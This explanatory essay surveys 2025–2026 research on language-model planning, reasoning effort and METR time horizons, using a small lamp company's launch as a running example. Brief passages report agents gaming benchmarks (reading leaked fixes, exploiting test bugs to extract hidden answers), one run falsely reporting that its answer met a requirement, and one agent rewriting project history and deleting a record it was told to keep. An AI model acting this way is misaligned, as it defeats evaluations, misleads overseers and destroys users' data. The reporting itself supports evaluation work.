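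When a classical planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model may return a complete plan that doesn't work. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 68% of the 360 tasks and failed on the other 115. The researchers chose hard tasks, so 68% is not its pass rate on everyday problems. But at that rate nobody could safely use its plans without a checker, and the lamp company has no checker for most of its launch.

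### Was it the reasoning?

GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's reasoning training probably caused the jump. Their other results fit that explanation, since all five reasoning models solved at least 157 tasks and neither of the two older models solved more than 20.

But this compares two different models, and the study didn't test GPT-5 with less reasoning. Scores can differ widely even between models that both reason before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. A cleaner test would run GPT-5 on the same 360 tasks at several reasoning effort settings.

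### One box in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models failed at a much simpler task. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The researchers reduced the game to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction, so the only difficulty is making the right number of moves.

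The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long and ran in four directions. Three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted every corridor eight times. Accuracy declined consistently once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely in the longest corridors.

The GPT models ran at medium effort, and reasoning and answer together had to fit within 32,768 tokens. A plan counted only if it matched the shortest solution exactly, so 49 moves instead of 50 scored zero. A plan that stepped back once before pushing the box to its goal would also have failed.

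In long corridors, the models often ran out of tokens. Monti and colleagues found that this happened mainly because the models kept repeating the same action or thought, so a higher limit might not have helped much. Scores that gave credit for partly correct plans also declined with corridor length. The researchers attributed most of the errors to miscounting.

In a later experiment, GPT-5-mini had access to a classical planner. A human had already written the rules of Sokoban in PDDL, so the model only had to describe the corridor, and the planner would find the moves. This improved accuracy only modestly. Syntax errors occurred seven times across 320 trials. Far more often, the model wrote a valid description of the wrong corridor, and the planner correctly solved that one instead. Because the planner did all the planning, most of the remaining failures came from the model misreading the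 map.

The preprint's abstract nevertheless attributed the decline beyond 25 moves to "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", and took the disappointing results with the planner as a sign of "inherent architectural limitations". In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Monti and colleagues gave a more careful explanation that fits their evidence better. They attributed the decline to errors that accumulate when a model writes its answer in a single pass, and identified counting characters and tracking simple changes as the weak points. Both versions suggest that more inference-time computation might not fix the problem, but the experiments didn't test this directly because they used only one effort setting.

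### How can both results be right?

The difference between a valid plan of 1,729 steps and failure after 25 moves is most likely due to how the problems were presented to the models. SokoBench shows distance as a row of identical characters, which a model has to count. A PDDL file names each object and states how places connect, so the model can move from one named place to the next.

The choice of models probably explains some of the gap, since GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5 and SokoBench did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning effort is a less likely cause, because both studies used the default setting for the GPT models. SokoBench also had a token limit half the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and it used exact-match scoring, which is stricter than VAL's.

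The two studies also report different quantities. Corrêa and colleagues count solved tasks, while Monti and colleagues report the success rate at each length. A count of solved tasks can include some valid plans of more than 200 steps even if the model fails on most tasks of that length.

Numbering the squares on the maps could test the counting explanation. If the models then solved corridors of 100 squares, the 25-move limit would have been a limit on counting. Monti and colleagues suggest numbered grids for future work.

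### The Illusion of Thinking

An earlier dispute was also about whether a wrong answer to a puzzle was a failure of planning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

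The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same underlying model. In one comparison, they gave the models in each pair the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and all the models failed on the largest.

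The Claude comparison is better evidence that reasoning helps than the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, because it keeps the same model. The equal budget let the version without thinking make more attempts, and a perfect checker picked out any success, but the thinking version still did better on the medium-sized puzzles. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in their training.

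The paper became controversial for its results on the largest puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero, and near that point the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have fundamental limits. SokoBench did not reproduce the drop in reasoning, since its models used more tokens as the corridors grew longer.

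*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One objection concerned the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks would take roughly 328,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000. Some answers also stopped partway with a remark that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long.

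Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had still marked models as failing these puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics, and corrects an earlier draft of the comment that overestimated how much text the models needed to write.

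In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They point out that the models were already failing at eight disks. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, the models began failing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random token sampling, and its accuracy still collapsed.

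The objections were right that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable river crossings were poor tests, but they don't explain the failures on small puzzles. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit and suggests that the models stopped early, but stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move at step 40.

The programming result is useful in practice, because someone who needs a schedule can use it whether the model worked it out in text or through a program. But it is limited evidence of planning, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is well known and probably in the training data.

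The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far a model can plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at the 11-move River Crossing. Lawsen notes that a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas other puzzles require a choice between many options. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are also rarer in the training data.

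### Easy steps that depend on each other

*LongCoT* (2026) is a set of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can solve each step on its own, but the steps depend on one another, and a full solution takes tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. At release, GPT 5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%.

Gemini 3 Pro had solved 233 of the 360 planning tasks, or 65%, so success at formal planning doesn't carry over to every long chain of reasoning. One reason may be that a planning task usually has many valid solutions, and a plan can take a detour and still reach the goal, whereas in a problem with one correct answer, a single wrong intermediate result can make the final answer wrong.

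The low scores are from launch, and newer models may do better. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same 65,536-token limit as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it couldn't have finished the longest problems, however well it reasoned.

### What a valid plan leaves out

VAL would approve the van's seven-step plan, but the plan may still fail if the description of the problem is wrong. In PDDL, loading the samples always works if the van and the samples are at the factory. On the day, the samples might not be finished, or the van might break down on the way. Valmeekam and colleagues describe this kind of planning, in which the result of every action is certain, as one of the simpler classes.

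The tasks also left out dates and money, which matter to almost any launch. Corrêa and colleagues say that planning with time and numerical quantities is still an open challenge for language models. A PDDL problem can include both, but if it gives the wrong lead time for the moulds, even a perfect planner's schedule will contain that error.

Writing the description is itself hard. GPT-5-mini, for example, miscounted corridors. When Vyas and colleagues asked older models to turn plain-language instructions into PDDL problems, the best one produced an equivalent problem only about 32% of the time. Newer models are probably better at this, but they still couldn't fill in facts the owner doesn't know.

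PlanBench does include a test of replanning, in which the model is told of an unexpected change and has to revise its plan. But the test doesn't require the model to detect the change or decide whether the goal still makes sense. In July, a chain of shops might offer to buy 5,000 lamps on condition that the company stays away from the fair. VAL would still mark the March plan as valid, because that plan gets the samples and the stand to the fair.

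## Does the same model do better when it thinks longer?

GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4.1 on planning, but that comparison does not show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning. Several studies from 2026 test this by varying the reasoning effort while keeping the model the same.

Comparisons between models can even be misleading. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts as buyer and seller. Each round of delay made a deal worth less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, a deal in the third round counted for 0.9², or 81%, of its full value. When Liang and Xu raised the reasoning effort, the value of the deals after the deduction for delay went up, while their value before the deduction did not change significantly, so the extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly by producing agreement sooner. Comparing models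 might suggest instead that better reasoning slows bargaining down, because the developers' strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average and their weakest took 2.75.

### One question, one reply

The cleanest tests give the model one reply and no tools, so a higher effort setting can change only what the model writes. Sun and colleagues tested eight models this way, four from OpenAI and Anthropic and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. One test used 30 problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, with ten attempts at each.

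GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three OpenAI models in the study, answered 25% of questions correctly with reasoning switched off. It scored 76% at low effort, 85% at medium, 95% at high and 97% at "xhigh", the highest setting tested for it. Switching from no reasoning to low effort added about 50 percentage points, while moving from high to xhigh added two.

Seven of the eight models scored higher at their top setting than at their lowest setting with reasoning on. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 96% to 95%, a difference well within chance. Results on graduate-level science questions were similar. Inkling, an open-weight model, rose from 65% at low effort to 88% at its maximum, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 91% to 93%.

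Li and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning past a certain length does harm. These results show little sign of that on questions of this kind at the settings tested. Harm could still appear at higher settings, because Sun and colleagues found the "max" setting of the OpenAI and Anthropic models too expensive to test.

Earlier studies were less favourable to long reasoning. Sun and colleagues cite work from 2025 that documented "overthinking", both on easy problems and in software agents. They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing agents, where higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The newer models still reason for longer than they need to on easy questions, but this rarely seems to reduce their accuracy on single questions.

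### When the model can also act

Sun and colleagues also ran the eight models as agents on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, and on a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve changing existing software. Each model attempted each task once at each setting. The table compares the lowest setting with reasoning on and the highest setting tested.

| Model | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
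|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% → 97% | 49% → 71% | 48% → 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% → 97% | 65% → 74% | 50% → 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% → 100% | 76% → 82% | 59% → 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% → 97% | 57% → 75% | 57% → 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% → 91% | 72% → 72% | 55% → 43% |
| Inkling | 78% → 94% | 31% → 37% | 25% → 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% → 91% | 78% → 73% | 55% → 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% → 95% | 56% → 70% | 55% → 73% |
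| Average | 83% → 95% | 61% → 69% | 50% → 59% |

The average gain is about eight points on each of the agentic tests, but the gains vary much more than on AIME. Some of that variation is noise, because a score from a single run of 89 tasks has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus nine points, and the margin is wider with 44 tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, where it thinks longer, but the drop could easily be due to chance. At xhigh, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high and failed eight that it had solved. If each of those 13 tasks had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

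Sun and colleagues checked whether such losses persist across repeated runs by analysing published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four runs at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven when moved from high to xhigh.

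Even this stricter count can mislead, because a task with a 30% chance of success at both settings will look "lost" about 18% of the time. Sun and colleagues say the reversals occur about as often as expected by chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder.

The same runs contain some of the best evidence that higher effort does help agents. Sun and colleagues estimated how often a model would succeed if it could retry once after a failure, with both tries at the same setting:

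| Model | Two tries at low effort | Two tries at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 64% |

Both columns show results for two tries, so extra tries can't explain the difference. More tries at low effort would not have helped Luna much, since it solved only five of the 113 tasks with four tries.

### What does higher effort pay for?

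At higher effort settings, an agent takes more actions as well as reasoning for longer, so the gains can't all be attributed to longer reasoning. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the agent called the model 14.7 times per task at low effort and 28.4 times at xhigh. Each call processes the growing record of the work again, and this repeated input accounted for 69–91% of the cost on DeepSWE, compared with at most 15% for reasoning.

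With thinking switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75% of the terminal tasks, as many as at xhigh effort and far more than the 57% it solved at low effort. This is probably because the "none" and "low" settings change different things. For "none", Sun and colleagues disabled thinking, whereas for "low" they left it on and lowered the effort setting, which also reduces tool use. The model may therefore have worked more thoroughly with thinking off than at low effort. Each task was run only once, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

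Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort. The highest effort can also waste a lot of money. Across the study, it cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model could solve at either setting.

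Some of the additional work is checking. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. But checks help only if they test the right thing. On a DNA design task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the official test found that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort did more checking but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

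The agents also looked for existing answers more often at higher effort. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a project's files could include its later history, which contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro | Low effort | xhigh |
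|---|---|---|
| Original version | 61% | 77% |
| Corrected version | 59% | 59% |

The whole gain disappeared. Several other models kept their gains, as the earlier table shows, so retrieval doesn't explain the gains in general. But on any benchmark whose answers a model can find, higher effort can look like better reasoning.

Other features of the study also put higher effort at a disadvantage. A SWE-Bench Pro run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if its solution was correct, and each terminal task had the same time limit at every effort setting. Some of the apparent harm from long reasoning may therefore come from reaching these cost and time limits. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Together AI, which sells access to models and hosted the open-weight ones for the study. Their main advice is to buy less reasoning, which does not obviously benefit a company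 that charges for it.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed reasoning more directly in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*. They had a language model mark passages in an agent's record that repeated known information or added nothing. They then deleted those passages and let the agent continue. They could remove 41–46% of Kimi K3's reasoning during a run while largely preserving its performance on software and general tool-use tasks.

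The rest of the reasoning mattered. On the software tasks, deleting only the marked passages significantly changed what the agent tended to do next in 3% of turns, compared with 25% when Zeng and colleagues deleted all earlier reasoning. The most harmful cut was removing the marked passages right after the first turn of the tool-use tasks, which lowered success from 75% to 66%, with nine tasks lost and none gained.

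That exception might mean that early reasoning, where an agent often settles its approach, is harder to do without. In these deletion tests, however, the researchers removed each passage only after the agent had written it and chosen an action. The results therefore show that the agent could do without the passage later, but not that it could have skipped that reasoning originally.

### Thinking longer only after a failure

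If most tasks don't need the top setting, a buyer could start with a low setting and pay for a higher one only when the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues call this naive laddering. The model first works at the lowest setting that has reasoning turned on. If an outside check rejects the result, the model starts again at its highest setting.

Laddering matched or beat the top setting for every model on every benchmark. This was guaranteed, because the researchers assembled the result from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either run had solved it. Laddering could still have cost more, since a failed first attempt adds to the bill. Compared with always using the top setting, the median saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, laddering cost less for four models and more for four.

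A fairer comparison gives both policies two tries. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80% of tasks for $6.04 each with two xhigh tries, and 77% for $3.80 each with one low try followed by one xhigh try. Most buyers would probably accept a success rate three points lower for that saving.

Sun and colleagues asked the models to pick an effort level from the task description, but the results were not consistently better than picking at random.

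For the lamp launch, laddering would work only for faults that a program can catch, such as a fallback the company can't afford.

### When the facts change during the work

Conditions usually change during months-long work. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of change on a small scale. An agent has 28 tools with meaningless names and has to find out what each does by trying it. It then uses them to complete five tasks in a row, with at most 100 actions per task. In the harder version, a quarter of the tool names switch to other tools between tasks, without warning.

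Higher effort made a large difference. Each figure in the table is the share of 20 sequences in which the agent completed all five tasks.

| Model | Names stay the same | Names change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low → high effort | 55% → 100% | 10% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low → high effort | 85% → 100% | 60% → 100% |

At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended every failed sequence before using all its actions, while Claude Sonnet 5 never stopped early but ran out of actions. Higher effort may therefore have helped Gemini partly by making it continue for longer.

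Neither model consistently used a clever way to recover from the changes. Between tasks, seven tool names rotate around a ring, each moving to the next tool. Suppose the old name for the file reader now lists users. An agent that remembers the old name for listing users can try that name next, see what it does now, and continue around the ring until it finds the file reader, which takes at most six extra calls.

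A task needs four of the 28 tools, so the chance that at least one has moved is 1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4), or about 71%. On average, the recovery should take about 0.71 × 6 = 4.25 extra calls per task. Claude Sonnet 5 used about nine times that number at low effort and seven to eight times at medium and high effort. It followed the ring on 14% of its opportunities at both low and high effort, barely above the 11% expected from random choice.

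More reasoning made the models' search more thorough and less repetitive, though it didn't lead them to the better method. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 made 132 calls per sequence to names it had already explored, down from 164 at low effort. With changing names, it also used slightly fewer tokens per completed task at high effort than at low, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used about the same number. Toh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that more reasoning "only amplifies this expensive brute-force search", but their figures show a considerable benefit for someone who needs the work done.

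Conflicting reports cause a different problem. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 tasks in which other agents' messages were out of date or contradicted the evidence. For example, a message might say a software update had worked, while a screenshot showed the system failing. The agent had to work out what was true, repair the system and complete the handover.

Ten models ran at low, medium and high effort. Seven passed a larger share of tasks at high effort than at low, one passed the same share, and two passed a smaller share. Most of the changes were small. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gain, from 14% to 21%, while Claude Opus 5 rose only from 23.5% to 25.2% and did no better at high effort than at medium.

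Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, the clearest case of harm in any of these studies. At high effort, it reached its limit of 20 steps on 89% of tasks. Lai and colleagues blame loops of thought in one passage and repetitive tool calls in another. Repetitive tool calls better explain why it reached the step limit, since longer thought within a step uses more tokens but not more steps. A tight limit can also understate a model's ability. The related Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 13% of tasks with 20 steps and 29% with 40.

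### Twelve hours on one job

The longest comparison of reasoning effort here is in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). An agent had 12 hours and four powerful processors to build software that serves a large language model to many users at once. The score was simulated income per processor-hour, and SGLang, a widely used system built by people, scored $8.18.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not improve steadily with effort. It earned $11.07 at medium effort, $7.31 at high and $11.52 at max. The medium run earned 96% as much as the max run and cost 65% as much.

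Working time explains these results better than the effort setting does. The agent had instructions to use the full 12 hours, but it stopped after 3.8 hours at low effort, 7.2 at high, 9.4 at medium and 10.9 at xhigh. Each longer run earned more. Thinking per model call did increase with the effort setting, from 477 tokens at low to 722 at xhigh.

GPT-6.1 Sol beat SGLang only at max effort, where it earned $9.70. Its other runs earned between $1.55 and $6.29. Most of those runs continued until shortly before the deadline, so working time can't explain the whole difference. Zhou and colleagues trace it to design choices. For example, only the medium, xhigh and max runs split the model across all four processors so that the processors worked on each request together.

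The experiment ran each setting only once, so a single lucky or unlucky decision could account for much of the pattern. A real project also happens only once. The lamp company will choose one supplier in March, and if the model chooses the wrong one, it can spend the next five months working from that mistake even if it carries out the rest of the plan well.

### Do the gains grow with the length of the task?

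On single questions, accuracy rises steeply with the first increases in reasoning effort and then flattens. Small gains in accuracy matter more in a long job, because errors compound. At its AIME success rates, GPT-5.6 Luna would solve ten independent problems in a row 6% of the time at low effort, 58% at high and 71% at xhigh. The two-point gain per problem from high to xhigh would raise the chance of solving all ten by about 13 points.

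Some of the evidence fits this argument. In the test with changing tool names, Claude Sonnet 5 solved an average of 4.5 out of five tasks at low effort and all five at high effort. This modest gain per task raised the share of completed sequences from 60% to 100%.

The results of Lai and colleagues don't fit the idea that gains from longer thinking automatically grow with task length. They sorted their tasks by the number of steps in a reference solution. Across nine models, excluding Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising effort from low to high improved scores by an average of 2.7 points on tasks of up to nine steps, 3.0 points on tasks of 10 or 11 steps, and 0.2 points on longer ones. Differences this small could be chance. The agents also had little room for extra work on the longest tasks, which needed 18 of the 20 steps allowed.

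| Study | Design | Horizon | Effect of more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, single questions | Eight models, 4–10 attempts per question | One reply | Gains for nearly every model, flattening near the top |
| Sun and colleagues, agents | Eight models, one run per task | Up to 250 model calls on software tasks | Average gain of about eight points, very uneven |
| Toh and colleagues | Two models, 20 sequences per setting | Five tasks, up to 500 actions | Large gains, without the best strategy |
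| Lai and colleagues | Ten models, 600 tasks | Usually up to 20 steps | Small gains for most, a large loss for one |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two agents, one run per setting | 12 hours | No steady gain |
| Liang and Xu | Two agents bargain over a contract | About three rounds | Similar deals, apparently sooner |

The single-question tests are probably the best guide to the part of a six-month plan that depends only on the brief, such as whether the lamp company can afford its fallback. For that part, the owner has good reason to choose a setting above the lowest, but less reason to expect much from the highest.

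The agentic tests are closer to carrying out the launch, but none lasts longer than 12 hours, and none requires a model to commit in advance to a plan that other people will follow. An agent in these tests also sees the results of most actions within seconds or minutes, whereas a mistake in the launch plan could stay hidden for months.

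## How long a piece of work can AI systems carry through reliably?

The lamp launch could fail even with a sound plan if whoever carries it out makes mistakes. If the owner gives the work to an agent, the agent has to keep the same cash sheet and list of dates correct for 184 days. The length of job that a model can finish therefore limits what it can do with even a good plan.

### Following a plan that someone else wrote

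In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because they supplied both the plan (the sequence of words) and the necessary knowledge (the dictionary), a model could fail only in execution.

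All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The models also made more mistakes per turn as the runs went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the record or the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But every model without thinking, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the record increased. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors.

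Thinking stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy in Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, the models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a record of only wrong answers as after a record of only correct ones. Telling models with thinking switched off to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one reply. The researchers measured how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, none of the large models they tried managed more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Majority voting among many short answers helped only marginally, which suggests that a longer chain of reasoning mattered more than the number of tokens.

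This is some of the clearest evidence that longer reasoning helps with long work, though the models date from 2025 and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also found that the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. An agent running the launch in July would have to check, for instance, what it promised the supplier in April.

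### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test includes over a hundred software tasks. It estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, usually by timing people, and then has a model attempt it. METR fits a curve to the results, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes in this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same formula as h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1.

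The first five figures in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

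The table compares different models, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* offers a rough hint. It estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, had a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without any written reasoning. This estimate isn't directly comparable with METR's figures because it comes from a different set of tasks, many of them puzzles, and Astra solved nearly all of them.

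The most recent values in METR's series are the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR more often has to guess how long those take people. The choice of statistical method also matters more now. METR's correction of a modelling mistake in March (METR, 2026) lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which is why Mythos Preview has only a lower bound.

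Cheating complicates the measurement further. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

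### From half the time to nearly always

An owner with one launch and $120,000 needs much better odds than 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h of work, as with radioactive decay:

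P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 times the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about 5 hours 9 minutes and the 99% horizon is 14 minutes.

Published 80% time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview are shorter than Ord's model predicts. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 5 hours (32%). One published figure is 3 hours 6 minutes (19%), and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours (25%). If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the gap is wider.

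The next table shows what each assumption implies. The last two columns each use METR's type of curve, drawn through 50% at 16 hours and one of the two 80% figures.

| | Constant failure rate | METR-type curve, 80% at 4 h | METR-type curve, 80% at 3 h 6 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 4 h | 3 h 6 min |
| 98% horizon | 28 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 min | 10 min | 4 min |
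| Success on a 167-hour task | 0.07% | 9% | 12% |

Nobody has measured the values in the lower three rows, which are calculated from the shape of the curve. A few badly specified tasks could make the real 98% horizon shorter than any of these estimates. Still, the 98% horizon is under half an hour in all three columns. For a task that takes a working month, however, the curves differ by a factor of more than 100.

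Ord later changed his mind, and Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent that had got through the first month of the launch would be less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao argues that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 32 hours on half of all tasks and 2 hours on the rest, and its failure rate stays constant within each task. Its overall 50% horizon is about 6 hours and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 20 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 22% of the 50% horizon, even though every task follows Ord's original model. The failure rate seems to decline because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier group.

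Repeated runs can help to tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent's chance of succeeding twice at a four-hour task should equal its chance of succeeding once at an eight-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the two four-hour successes should be less likely than the one eight-hour success, and if it rises, they should be more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. For the five leading models in the original release, the results suggested that the failure rate rises during a task. In the newer TH1.1 release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

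The test depends on the assumption that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. Zhao also notes that the apparent rise could instead mean that human working time only loosely measures how difficult a task is for a model. METR's figures therefore don't yet show whether a long project becomes safer or riskier as it proceeds.

Repeated runs show that success depends heavily on the particular task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that repeated runs of the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon shrinks to about 7 hours. Under Ord's constant failure rate, it would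 shrink to 4 hours.

### When would the horizon reach a month?

METR's original 2025 plot showed horizons doubling about every seven months, as Sinha and colleagues note, but the pace has since increased. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. At four months each, these would take 13 to 14 months, so the 50% horizon would reach one month around mid-2027.

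Horizons at higher success rates would take longer to reach 167 hours. If the curve kept its shape, the 80% horizon would take another eight or nine months, and the 98% horizon would take 36 to 40 months in total from the spring of 2026.

I would not put much weight on any of these dates, and nor should the owner.

The projection starts from a lower bound, measured on a suite that had too few hard tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, gives a sense of how much the starting point matters. AI systems would reach month-long tasks in 20 months if the projection started from the lower end, and in about five months if it started from the upper end.

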